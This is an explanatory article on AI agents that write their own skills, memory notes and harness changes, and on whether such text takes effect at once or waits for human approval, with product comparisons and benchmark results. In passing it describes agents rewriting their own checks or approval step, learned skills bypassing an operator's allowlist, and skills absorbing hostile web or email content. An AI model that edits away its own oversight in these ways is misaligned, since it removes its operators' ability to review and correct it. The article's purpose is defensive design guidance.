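# Instructions an AI Agent Writes for Itself: Immediate Use or Human Approval

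## Self-written instructions and the moment they take effect

A self-written instruction is any text or code an AI agent writes that guides its own later behaviour. It may be a ten-line script, a saved procedure, a note about a user's preferences, a rule for every task, or a change to the program that runs the agent. Nearly all of these instructions are readable, so a person can open the file and correct or delete them. Some developers let the instructions take effect as soon as the agent saves them, while others require someone to approve them first.

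### How saved text becomes part of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and by itself it keeps nothing between calls. To get work out of it, developers surround it with ordinary software called a harness or, interchangeably, a scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness sends the model a prompt and reads the reply. If the reply calls for a tool, for example to run a command or open a file, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that without this loop the system answers once and stops, which makes it a generator and not an agent.

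Apart from its training, the model has only the text that the harness puts together for it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that assembles its opening prompt from six blocks: a persona, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on tools, facts about the machine, behavioural rules, and skills. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the memory, rules and skills are stored in files, and the agent has a tool for writing files. If the model adds a paragraph to one of those files on Monday, the harness copies it into the prompt on Tuesday alongside the instructions that people wrote, and the model has no memory of having written it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts prompts and skills, like code, as parts of the harness, so by that definition an agent that saves a skill has edited its own harness.

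A self-written instruction differs from the agent's ordinary output. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a coding agent that repairs a program changes the program, but it changes itself only if something from the job remains and shapes a later job. They also separate four events that are easy to confuse: the agent observes something, proposes a change to itself, adopts the change, and reuses it. A self-written instruction takes effect at adoption, when it becomes available for later work to follow. This can happen long after the observation, as when an agent notices an error within a second but adopts no change until a week later.

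The practice of storing working code as reusable skills goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote small programs that acted in the game, with up to four rounds of correction before the agent moved on to another task. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether each program had completed its task. Programs that passed went into a library, and for each new task the agent retrieved the five most relevant ones. No person approved any of the programs, and there was little reason to require approval inside a game.

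Since then the stored item has grown from game code into folders of plain-language instructions that agents use on real machines. Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard in December 2025. Three months later *EvoSkill* (2026) still described most skills as hand-written, so the format spread before the self-writing did. Research has moved quickly, though. Zhou and colleagues collected 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves, two of them from 2023 and 75 from the first three quarters of 2026. In 94 of the 108 the main target is the agent's stored resources or its program, with the model's trained parameters left for the other 14. (Parameters are numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so changes to them fall outside the definition above.)

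### Five kinds, from the briefest to the most lasting

A script that the agent runs only once is the shortest-lived kind of self-written instruction. An agent that has to search forty log files, for example, may write a few lines of code to do it, run the code and never use it again. Zhou and colleagues cite Live-SWE-agent, which writes and revises small utilities like this while repairing a program. Such a script counts as a self-written instruction because it steers the remaining steps of the task. It stops influencing the agent when the task ends, but changes it made, such as deleting a folder, may last.

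A saved skill is a procedure that the agent keeps after a task ends and loads when a later task calls for it. It is usually a readable file named SKILL.md, with optional scripts beside it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more exactly, with four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent can call it. This definition distinguishes a skill from a tool, which is a single operation with no decisions inside it, and from a plan, which applies to only one job. A skill can stay on disk for years, but it affects only the tasks for which the agent loads it.

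Memory notes affect a wider range of tasks. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing projects, and where to look things up. It loads an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the model's context at the start of every conversation, so each line in the index is present even during unrelated tasks. The model opens the longer notes as it needs them. Jiang and colleagues distinguish memory, which stores what happened, from skills, which store how to act. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a stored fact can also change how an agent acts. For example, an agent that reads "The staging database holds only test data" will be readier to wipe the database.

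Agents also take instructions from a standing rule file, which is CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many others. People were meant to write these files and mostly do, but the agent can draft a first version from the code it finds or add a rule when a user asks. The harness loads the whole file at the start of each session. Claude Code's memory notes stay on one machine, but a team shares its project rule file along with the code, so a sentence written by one agent can influence the agents of a dozen colleagues. According to Anthropic, Claude treats both rule files and memory notes as context and isn't guaranteed to follow them strictly, so a user who needs to block an action whatever the model decides has to put the block into the software.

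The most lasting kind of self-written instruction is a change to the agent's own program. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when work may stop. An agent that rewrites its harness can alter any of these. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, picks an agent from an archive, has a model modify that agent's source code, tests the result on coding tasks and keeps several lines of descent for further changes. Zhou and colleagues observe that a misleading memory affects the tasks that retrieve it, while a changed rule about when to stop or what to check may affect every task that passes through the harness. The model can also disregard a bad sentence in a note, but it cannot disregard the removal of a check from the program.

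### The deploy-staging skill

Suppose a small company asks its coding agent, on a Thursday, to put a new version of its web application on the staging server, the private copy where staff try out changes before customers see them. The first attempt fails because the build needs a settings file that nobody has documented. The second fails because a migration, an update to the structure of the database, stops halfway. The agent wipes the staging database, which contains only invented test records, and runs the migration again on the empty database. This time the deployment succeeds. The agent then writes down what worked:

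```
---
name: deploy-staging
description: Puts the current build on the staging server.
  Use when someone asks to deploy to staging.
---
1. Run the test suite.
2. Load staging.env before building.
3. Run the database migration, then restart the service.
4. If the migration fails, reset the staging database
   and run the migration again.
```

Claude Code already has a command that gets a project's application running from a clean environment. It records the installation commands, settings and launch script that worked, and saves them as a skill for later agents in the same project to follow.

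A person could step in when the agent saves the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill added to an existing skills folder in Claude Code takes effect during the current session, so saving the skill also adopts it unless somebody has added a step in between. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* adds such a step. The draft is saved as PROPOSAL.md, and the agent does not run it until an apply step turns it into SKILL.md. A person's consent at this point is adoption approval. The reviewer reads a text, with no command waiting, and has to judge whether these four lines are a good way to deploy to staging in general.

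The next week, a colleague asks the agent to put Friday's build on staging. The harness has already put the name and description of every installed skill in the opening prompt, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes. The model finds that the deploy-staging entry matches the request and opens the full file. The tests pass, the settings load, the migration fails again, and the agent reaches step 4. But this week the staging database holds three days of work that the sales team entered for a customer demonstration.

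A person could also step in here through action approval, which means consenting to a single command or tool call before it runs, in this case the command that resets the database. Whoever gets that request on Friday can find out about the demonstration. The reviewer who read the skill eight days earlier could not have known about the demonstration because it did not exist yet.

Approving a skill and approving an action the skill calls for are separate consents. Someone who approved the skill agreed that the agent may follow the procedure in future, but did not agree to lose this particular data. If the agent asked on Thursday before wiping the test records and someone said yes, that person agreed to one wipe of one database, not to making it the standard response to a failed migration. When the agent writes a script and runs it straight away, one approval covers both the text and the action,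 since the script has no other use. This may be why people also treat the two approvals as one for skills, where doing so misleads them.

Software can combine the two approvals, and reviewers have to watch for this. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings normally decide whether a command needs consent, even while a skill is in use. But a skill file may contain a field called "allowed-tools", which lets the agent use the listed tools without asking while the skill is active. A person who approves a deploy-staging file with database commands in that field has approved the resets in advance, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic warns users to review a project's skills before trusting the project, because a skill's own file can grant it broad tool access. A different field stops the model from loading the skill unprompted, and Anthropic recommends it for work with side effects, such as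 deployment. A person then chooses when to use the skill each time, but that choice isn't consent to every command that follows.

### Using the text at once, or waiting

Immediate use lets the agent that learned about the missing settings file on Thursday evening apply the lesson to the next deployment an hour later, when nobody is at a desk to approve it. Use also reveals faults that a reader might miss. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves small programs it has written, makes them available immediately and rewrites them when they fail. Its program for generating project descriptions worked for only one project on the first run and had a fragile fallback on the second, and by the third the system had replaced the weak part with something sturdier. This is one demonstration by the system's own makers, but the sequence is plausible, and an approval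 step before each version would have slowed it down. The agent's instructions also remain auditable, which means that someone could inspect them, not that anyone has. If the harness saves the previous version before every change, a person who finds step 4 on Monday can restore the file as it was, although this won't undo what happened to the sales team's data.

Waiting for approval lets a reviewer stop a mistake before the agent repeats it. OpenClaw's reason is that a user can ignore one bad answer, while a bad skill can become part of how the agent does future work. A new skill also usually rests on a single job, and success on that job shows only that the steps worked under that day's conditions. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about tests, which can validate a repair without validating the general rule an agent draws from it. Step 4 is a rule of that sort. It was harmless on the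 day the agent learned it, and a reviewer who knows what else the company keeps on staging would probably remove it in under a minute. Until that review, though, the rest of the skill goes unused, including the useful line about the settings file, and the agent may spend another evening rediscovering what it had already written down.

The benefit of waiting for approval depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer, human or automatic, stops. A person who stops seven bad drafts out of ten has a catch rate of 70 per cent, and the other three go live with that person's approval. The rate can fall through approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate, and an agent that proposes a skill after every task produces many requests. Immediate use relies more on limiting damage, often with a sandbox, an isolated environment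 that restricts which files, networks and programs the agent's code can reach. AgentFactory gives each task its own workspace so that a failed revision does not spoil the saved library. A sandbox would protect the company in the example less, because an agent that deploys to staging needs access to the staging database.

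## What existing agents let through and what they hold for approval

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps or a browser page. In May 2026, skills the agent drafted waited for a person's approval by default. By late November, they took effect immediately unless the user chose to require approval. The documentation from those six months covers both arrangements, so it shows what else the developers removed with the approval step and what they added. Hermes Agent, NanoClaw and Microsoft's Agent Framework have different rules for what needs approval.

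### OpenClaw's changes of default

On 25 May 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* described Skill Workshop as an experimental add-on that stayed off until a user enabled it. It looked for lessons worth keeping in two ways. It searched the user's messages for phrases such as "next time" and "from now on". Once the agent had done enough work, it also gave a separate run of the model up to 12,000 characters of recent conversation and asked for at most one new or changed skill. That run had no tools, so it could not write files. Its suggestion became a proposal, which by default someone had to apply before any skill changed. OpenClaw advised users to allow automatic writing only in trusted workspaces, and only after seeing what sort of skills the agent proposed there.

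By 31 May, OpenClaw was prompting the user by default whenever the agent wanted to apply or reject a proposal. A proposal to change an existing skill also recorded which version it was meant for and lapsed if the skill changed in the meantime, so that a person couldn't approve an edit to one version and have it applied to another.

In its 3 June post, OpenClaw defended the approval step by arguing that a bad skill carries over into future work. The review page had buttons to use, tweak or skip a skill. The post emphasized tweaking most, because a generated skill is often nearly right but has a missing step or a fallback that should be safer. Step 4 of the deploy-staging skill is such a fallback. A reviewer could have changed "reset the staging database" to "stop and ask" and kept the other three steps, which is better than approving or rejecting the whole file.

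Six weeks after the post, the approval prompt was off by default. According to its documentation of 15 July, OpenClaw still had the agent write a draft first, but the agent could then apply it without asking anyone. Background reviews, however, which were off unless the user enabled them, could write drafts but not apply them. The /learn command, which asks the agent to turn the current conversation into a skill, also stopped at a draft.

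In July, users could switch the prompt back on. It listed the proposal's identifier, the skill it would affect, a description, the number of supporting files and the length of the text, but not the instructions themselves. A hurried user could have approved deploy-staging from its description, "Puts the current build on the staging server", without seeing step 4.

The next change, documented in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, went further. New installations started in a mode called "auto", in which the agent could create and patch its own skills directly, sometimes in the same turn in which a skill had failed. Existing installations kept their settings. Two people running the same version could therefore have opposite rules, so anyone judging an installation has to check its setting.

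In that release, automatic learning could suggest improvements to skills that the user had written or that belonged to someone else, but it still could not rewrite or remove them by itself. The notes list the new default as "Make self-learning automatic by default" and give no reason for it. They also don't explain why they call the approval prompts that OpenClaw had dropped "redundant".

In September the developers changed where skills were stored. The May version had written them into the workspace, the folder for a particular project. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, as it stood on 10 September, describes them as stored in a directory belonging to one agent, and OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* presented this as keeping an agent's learned skills together across workspaces. Fewer agents would now use a given skill, but one agent would use it in more projects. In the example, a colleague's agent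 would no longer pick up the instruction to reset the database, but the agent that wrote it could use it in a second project, where the staging database might hold something quite different.

ClawDocs, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, gives the fullest account for October. According to the guide, automatic edits in the stable release 2026.10.4 created neither a proposal nor a saved copy. If that is right, edits for a time took effect without approval by default, and the only earlier versions to restore were backups made by a weekly review. A beta release published on 15 October then removed proposals entirely and began saving the previous version before every change.

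According to ClawDocs, the beta's upgrade tool also switched users who had chosen to review proposals from "propose" to "off", so they lost background learning rather than getting it without review. The tool exported their waiting drafts without installing them. This was the cautious choice, though a user who didn't read the notes might have wondered why the agent had stopped learning. ClawDocs traces the retirement to two code changes, pull requests 161057 and 168577. Neither the official documentation nor the guide appears to give OpenClaw's reasons for it.

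By 28 November OpenClaw again had a form of review, now called drafts, but the default was still "auto", which applied every change to a learned skill immediately. OpenClaw saved the previous version before each change and kept the newest ten versions of each skill. A user could press an undo button, say "undo" in the conversation, or restore a chosen version from the history. In the optional "propose" mode, background reviews saved their changes as drafts, and a draft for an existing skill opened as a diff showing the lines it would add and remove.

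The November option applies to background reviews. When a user asks the agent to save or update a skill, the change takes effect immediately in every mode, and the documentation doesn't mention holding repairs the agent makes during a task. A person who needs every skill approved therefore cannot rely on "propose" alone. They could deny the agent the tool that writes skills, but then it couldn't write skills at all.

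OpenClaw also limits each agent to 50 waiting drafts. While 50 are waiting, reviews save nothing new, so if a user turns on "propose" and forgets about it, the agent eventually stops learning in the background. To help with the backlog, the agent can read all the waiting drafts, merge related ones and recommend which to keep. It saves only what the user approves. The user is then partly approving the agent's summary of its proposals, which is quicker than reading each draft but gives the agent some influence over the decision.

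### What took the place of the approval step

The November version restricts the background review much more tightly than it restricts the agent at work. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, a review becomes due after ten calls to the model in one conversation and normally starts once the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. It works from a copy of the conversation with one instruction added. The model still sees all its usual tools, but only the skill-writing tool works, so the review cannot run a command or send a message. The review has to open an existing skill before changing it, and it makes at most one change.

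The reviewing model also has criteria for what to save. The task should be of a kind the user will ask for again, and the evidence should be a correction from the user, a method that worked after trial and error, or a faulty step in a skill the agent already has. The model should not save secrets, guesses, one-off tasks or facts about one codebase. Most OpenClaw reviews are expected to change nothing. Unlike the tool restriction, which holds whatever the model decides, these criteria depend on the model's judgement. It could easily misjudge, for example, whether a failed migration that went through after a database reset counts as "a method that worked after trial and error".

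People also need to be told about changes that go live without approval. OpenClaw's browser interface shows a row with the changed skill's name and an undo button. Notices in other chat channels are off by default, and Slack never gets them, so someone who talks to the agent only through Slack may use a changed skill for weeks without knowing it. The sample notice in the documentation describes an update to a skill called deploy-staging only as a "tightened" rollback step, so a reader has to open the skill to see what changed.

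OpenClaw also shortened the time before it archives an unused learned skill, from 90 days in July to 30 by November. This retires forgotten skills before the agent uses them again, but a bad skill that the agent uses every week stays active because each use restarts the count.

None of this refutes the argument of 3 June. In June, an OpenClaw draft had no effect until a person approved it, whereas in November the agent follows it until a person intervenes. How much protection undo gives depends largely on what the agent has done in the meantime. The change suits users who would have approved nearly everything anyway, but it suits the sales team in the example rather badly, because their data would be gone before anyone intervened.

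### Where three other products draw the line

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also writes its skills without approval by default. An optional gate called write_approval holds every skill write as a diff until the user accepts or refuses it. This covers more than OpenClaw's "propose" mode because it includes skills the agent saves during ordinary work as well as those from a background review. It also shows the reviewer the changed lines, which OpenClaw's July prompt did not.

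Reviewers can miss a harmful change in a diff because a changed line may be harmless by itself but harmful in combination with an old one. Suppose an agent has a skill that resets the staging database when a migration fails, and it proposes adding the line "Treat a migration that runs longer than five minutes as failed." The diff shows only that reasonable sentence, so a reviewer who does not open the rest of the file will not see that the change would make slow migrations wipe the database.

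NanoClaw, a smaller open-source alternative to OpenClaw, lets its agent edit its own memory directly. An administrator must approve before the agent installs a software package or connects a tool server (a program that gives an agent more tools, such as access to a calendar). Changes to NanoClaw's source code go to a separate builder agent.

Whether a change needs approval depends on what it adds to the agent's powers. A memory note changes what the model reads, while a package or tool server changes what it can do. How long the text lasts doesn't seem to matter, since a memory note can outlast a package. An administrator gets far fewer requests this way than if every note needed approval, and can perhaps give each one proper attention. Software can also enforce the division easily, because installing a package and editing a note are different operations, so the program doesn't have to judge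 what the text means.

It has a gap for the same reason. The note about test data on the staging database goes through as memory without an administrator seeing it, though it could lead to the database being wiped. Handing the work to the builder agent separates the agent that requests a change from the one that makes it, which is a sensible precaution against an agent rewriting its own limits. But the builder agent isn't a person, so the handover alone isn't adoption approval.

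Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that developers can turn on to require a person's approval before a skill's script runs. This is action approval, and the skill itself may have been live for months. In the staging example, the setting would help on the Friday if the skill kept its database reset in a script, because the approval request would arrive while the sales team's data was there to check. If step 4 remained a sentence in the skill file, the agent would carry it out with its ordinary command tool, and that tool's rules would determine whether anyone had to approve it. Developers who rely on the setting should therefore put dangerous steps in scripts.

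### A rule for sorting

Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent let an agent use skills it has written without human approval by default, and NanoClaw does the same for memory. When these products have held a change for approval, it usually affected text that belonged to someone else or gave the agent new powers. These choices are good evidence of what developers are willing to ship but weak evidence of what is safe, because OpenClaw, the only one of these products to have tried both immediate use and approval for skills, reports no figures on how many bad skills got through under either.

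The most explicit advice comes from the time when OpenClaw still held everything. In May OpenClaw listed the cases in which a user should not turn on automatic writing:

- the workspace contains sensitive procedures
- the agent works on untrusted input
- a broad team shares the skills
- the user is still adjusting the prompts or the scanner
- the model often handles hostile web pages or email

Two of these concern the material the agent was reading when it wrote the text, two concern the workspace and the people who share it, and the fourth concerns a system that isn't ready yet. Together with the defaults above, they suggest four questions to ask about a self-written instruction.

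Which kind of approval makes sense depends mostly on how long the text lasts. For a script that runs only once, a person should review the action. A saved skill or note can be used again, so adoption approval at least gives a person something to decide. Duration alone is a poor reason to hold a text, though, because a note that the user prefers short emails may last for years and do no harm.

It matters more which files, accounts and people the agent could affect by following the text, including through steps that look like facts. The most important distinction is whether somebody could reverse the effect. If a skill formats a report badly, the user can correct both the report and the skill. A skill that sends emails, spends money or deletes data may do its damage before anyone opens the history.

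The need for approval also depends on who else uses the instruction. A user who lets their own agent learn freely accepts the risk for themselves, more or less knowingly. If the agent edits a rule file that a dozen colleagues share, it exposes them to a risk they haven't accepted, and they may not know whom to ask when their agents start behaving differently. OpenClaw's August release followed this principle by letting automatic learning rewrite the agent's own skills but only suggest changes to other people's. Who uses a lesson also affects where it should go. OpenClaw now tells its agent to put knowledge about a codebase in the project's own documents rather than in a learned skill, because every agent working there reads those documents. Step 2 of deploy-staging, the line about the settings file, is this kind of knowledge. Moving it to a shared file means more agents will read it, so there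 is more reason to review it.

Last, a text may be able to alter permissions or the approval step itself. If it can, every other answer becomes unreliable, since the agent could save a harmless-looking change that removes the check on later ones. The "allowed-tools" field in a Claude Code skill is one example of text that can affect permissions. Less obviously, an OpenClaw operator can give an agent a list of the skills it may use, but skills the agent has written for itself bypass that list. A learned skill can therefore get around a restriction even if its text never mentions permissions, so a person has to check how the software treats the file as well as what it contains. The approval setting also needs protection, and OpenClaw has had a flaw that let its setting be overridden.

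A person setting the rule for an agent can put these questions in order and stop at the first one that applies:

1. If the text can change permissions, the checks on the agent or the approval step, hold it, however short it is.
2. If it ends with the task, skip adoption approval and decide which of its actions need consent.
3. If following it could do something outside the agent's own workspace that nobody could reverse, hold it, or remove that step and let the rest through.
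4. If other people or their agents will load it, hold it for someone who answers for the shared file.
5. Otherwise let it through, save the previous version, and tell the user where they will see it.

If the agent wrote a skill after reading web pages or emails from strangers, some of the skill's content may come from those sources, so it is reasonable to hold it even when the fifth line of this list would let it through. It also makes sense to hold everything during the first weeks with a new agent, as OpenClaw advised in May, because the user doesn't yet know what the agent tends to write.

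The deploy-staging skill needs approval under the third line. It is a saved skill with no permission field as written, and its fourth step can destroy data that restoring an earlier version of the skill would not recover. The agent can keep the first three steps immediately, with "stop and ask" in place of the reset, while the original fourth step waits for review by someone who knows what the staging database is used for. If the company shares the skill with the whole team, someone also needs to review the shortened version under the fourth line, but that reviewer has only a few harmless steps to check.

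Software can't always apply the third line. It can recognise a package installation or a permission field, and it can hold anything in a shared folder, but it can't reliably tell that a sentence about test data makes a deletion more likely. A company could have a model make that judgement, which may be wrong, or hold every new skill for an agent that has access to anything irreplaceable. For most small companies, it is probably enough to sort by the kind of file, as NanoClaw does, and require action approval for deletions, payments and outgoing messages, whatever the skill instructs. The note about test data would then get through, but the agent would still need approval to wipe the database.

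The defaults compare as follows. The OpenClaw rows give the arrangement in May 2026 and the one in late November.

| Agent | Kind of change | Default | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, May 2026 | Skill proposed by the agent, once the user had enabled the add-on | Waits for a person | Reject the proposal before it takes effect |
| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Skill the agent wrote for itself | Live at once; "propose" mode turns background changes into drafts | Restore one of the last ten versions; archive a skill that has no earlier version |
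| OpenClaw, November 2026 | Skill a person wrote | Outside Skill Workshop; the person edits it at its source | Whatever copies the owner keeps |
| Hermes Agent | Skill | Live at once; write_approval holds every write as a diff | Correct or delete the file; with the gate on, refuse the diff |
| NanoClaw | Memory | Live at once | Correct or delete the note |
| NanoClaw | Software package or tool server | Waits for an administrator | Refuse it, or remove it later |
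| NanoClaw | Source code | Goes to a separate builder agent | Earlier version of the code, if the owner keeps one |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Running a skill's script | Depends on the developer's approval setting | Refuse the run; the setting does not reverse a completed one |
| Claude Code | Skill saved in an existing skills folder | Live in the current session | Correct or delete the file |

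## Whether self-written instructions help, and how to test them

While a skill waits for approval, the user goes without any improvement it would have made. If the skill would have made no difference, the user loses nothing by waiting, and if it would have made the agent worse, the delay helps even when the reviewer never opens the file. So it makes sense to find out how much self-written skills improve an agent's work before arguing about approval. In the experiments so far, untested first drafts have added almost nothing or made results worse, while skills that an agent tested and revised several times have sometimes outperformed human-written ones.

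### What an untested draft is worth

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from flood prediction to spreadsheet work. Each task came with skills that people had written from existing expertise, and the task instructions never told the agent which skill to use. An automated test with fixed rules, rather than a person or model, decided whether the agent passed. The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and harness, and ran every task three times with skills and three times without, each in a new container.

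The expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some, the skill prescribed a more complicated procedure than the task needed, and in others it replaced an approach the model would have carried out well by itself.

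On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, agents received the task without the expert skills and were told to write a skill for it but not to solve it. In a new session, agents then attempted the task with only that skill installed. Pass rates were lower than with no skill, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert skills had raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

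To find out why, the researchers read a small number of runs in which the conditions had given very different results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never found its skill, neither opening nor mentioning the file. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skill and solved the task in a single run, and the writing could use up that run. One agent had already produced a correct 3D export while preparing its skill, but the run ended before it handed anything in. Other agents found their skill and made errors by following it. One skill specified that a scanned object's coordinates were in millimetres, and the resulting conversion made the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was right.

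These explanations are incomplete. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test for the scanned object to accept millimetres too, so the most striking error may not have been an error. An agent that never opens a skill would gain nothing from it, but that doesn't explain a fall of 11 points. A few runs are missing from the self-written condition and seem to count as failures, though they could account for at most about 3 points of the fall.

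An earlier version of SkillsBench, which Jiang and colleagues cite, reported that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. Expert skills raised them by 16.2 points, almost the same as in the current version. The amount of harm therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment, while the finding that a first draft doesn't help looks more reliable.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found no harm and little benefit from skills an agent wrote for itself. It tested nine models in 17,820 runs on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or checking one against a client's limits. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with expert skills and 0.371 with self-written skills. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.005 gain from self-written skills (the range of true values that fits the data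 reasonably well) runs from −0.002 to +0.011, so there may be no gain. The median run with self-written skills also used about twice as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

In this experiment the agents opened their own skills in 97.7 per cent of runs, so the problem probably lay in what the skills contained, or in the combined limit of 12 turns for writing the skills and solving the task. The comparison with expert skills is harder to interpret because those packages also included calculation tools that the other agents didn't have. For example, optimizing a portfolio of 30 shares requires a table of 900 numbers. The packaged scripts pass the table along exactly, whereas a model that copies it out introduces small errors that change the answer.

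In both experiments, an agent had to write a procedure for a job it had not yet done. The agent that wrote deploy-staging had already done the job, so it could record the missing settings file, which it could hardly have guessed beforehand. A skill like that is more likely to help, but neither experiment measured how much more likely. Bek and colleagues say that self-written skills may still be useful when an agent keeps, tests and corrects them over time, but they did not try this.

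### What repeated testing adds

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Skill∞*, on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks with five runs per task. Agents passed 45.5 per cent of runs with no skill, 42.9 per cent with a skill they had written in a single draft, 56.4 per cent with human-curated skills, and 60.7 per cent with skills that another agent had refined through repeated testing. The refining agent used the same model as the agents doing the tasks, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model.

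An agent that writes a single draft saves the skill file without testing it. In the refining loop, an agent runs the current skill on practice tasks and reads the record of each run to find the action that caused a failure. It then edits a copy of the skill and writes down what it changed, what improvement it expects, and what result would show that the change had failed. After it tests the new version, a separate session of the model reviews the change without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never open, or that don't work as written. The refining agent then chooses a version to continue from, which may be an older one. It can try up to four new versions of each skill.

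One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene, both separately and merged into groups. With the starting skill, which contained only general advice, the agent got all 60 separate parts right but misplaced a merged group because it ignored how the groups were nested. The refining agent added a script that handled the nesting and rewrote the skill's description so that agents would know when to open it. It also recorded that a merged file still outside the test's tolerance would mean the fix had failed. The refined skill passed all five final runs, while the starting skill had failed every final run.

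This loop would catch most of what went wrong in SkillsBench. Nobody tells the agent to open the skill, so a poor description is noticeable because agents ignore the skill. A wrong unit conversion would probably make a practice run fail. The skill is also written before the final runs, so writing it takes no time from them.

Tao and colleagues also let the refining agent improve its own instructions for refining. Without that step, the refined skills scored 55.9 per cent, about level with the human-curated ones. They attribute the remaining gain mainly to a stricter standard of evidence. When a new version scored the same as the old one, the agent had previously kept the new version 83 per cent of the time. Under its improved instructions, it first checked whether the failure it was trying to fix had become less severe, and it kept the new version 54 per cent of the time.

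The refining agent could read the tests and model solutions for its practice tasks, and software scored every run. Most agents don't get that help at work, and Tao and colleagues accept that their method suits only work that software can score reliably. The refined skills also did not help in every field. On the nine finance tasks, agents did slightly worse with them than with no skill, and on the seven cybersecurity tasks they added nothing, while human-curated skills added 17 points. Refining one skill took 8.7 million tokens of input on average, so refining makes sense only for a skill that the agent will use often. Because an agent may open a skill without asking anyone, the researchers recommend that people review what a refined skill does before deploying it.

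The table gives pass rates in per cent, except for Bek and colleagues, where it gives average scores out of 100. The experiments used different models and scoring rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | No skill | Agent's single draft | Human-written skill | Refined skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | not tested |
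| Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | not tested |
| Bek and colleagues, eight models | 36.6 | 37.1 | 52.8 | not tested |
| Tao and colleagues, Codex | 45.5 | 42.9 | 56.4 | 60.7 |

### How to test one skill

These averages can't tell a company whether its own deploy-staging skill is any good, but the company can run a small version of the same experiment:

1. Before any run, write down what counts as a pass and how much improvement would justify keeping the skill.
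2. Choose held-out tasks, meaning tasks that the skill should help with but that the agent did not see while writing or revising it.
3. Run each task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill installed and once without. Start a new session each time, keep the model and settings the same, and don't mention the skill in the request.
4. Record whether the agent passed, whether it opened the skill, and how much time and text it used.
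5. If the results lead to a revision, test the revised skill on new tasks.

Both runs should start in new sessions, because an old session may still contain the conversation in which the agent learned the lesson, which would also help the run without the skill. A memory note that repeats the lesson causes the same problem, so the tester should remove it for both runs.

Held-out tasks guard against skills that merely contain the answer. The most successful self-written skill that Li and colleagues examined was for repairing an unstable web page. Agents using it passed every run, while those using the human-curated skill passed none. But the agent had written it in the test environment. The skill named that page's faulty components and listed the elements the test would check, so it would have been little use on any other page.

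To test deploy-staging, the company could have the agent deploy ten builds it has not deployed before, each to a disposable copy of the staging server. Some builds should include a migration that fails, and at least one copy should have data in its database that somebody needs. If a pass requires only that the new version is running, step 4 will appear to work well, because wiping the database lets the migration succeed. The company must also require that the data is still there afterwards. Even then, the test mainly measures whether the skill is useful, and the company needs separate checks for harm.

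Suppose the agent passes five of the ten tasks without the skill and seven with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. It passes four tasks both times and fails two both times, so the difference comes from the other four, of which it passes three only with the skill and one only without it. If the skill made no difference, each of those four would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Four tosses give three or more heads 5 times in 16, or 31 per cent, so a useless skill could easily produce this result.

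With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the agent would do better with the skill on 30 and worse on 10, a result that chance alone would produce about once in 900 tests. If only ten tasks are available, a reasonable threshold is that at least five improve and none gets worse. A skill that makes no difference would reach that threshold at most once in 32 tests. Running the same ten tasks ten times each is much less useful than running 100 different ones, because the repeats reveal more about those ten tasks but little about how the skill would affect a new one.

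Chance is a problem in large studies too. Li and colleagues calculate the 95 per cent margin on a pass rate *p* over *n* runs as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Claude Code without skills, at 43 per cent over 261 runs, the margin is 6 points either way. The margin on the difference between two such rates is about 8.3 points, so the fall of 8.1 points for Claude Code could just about be due to chance, while the falls of more than 11 points are harder to attribute to it. This calculation is rough because it treats repeated runs of a task as independent and ignores the pairing.

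### Learning more from each pair of runs

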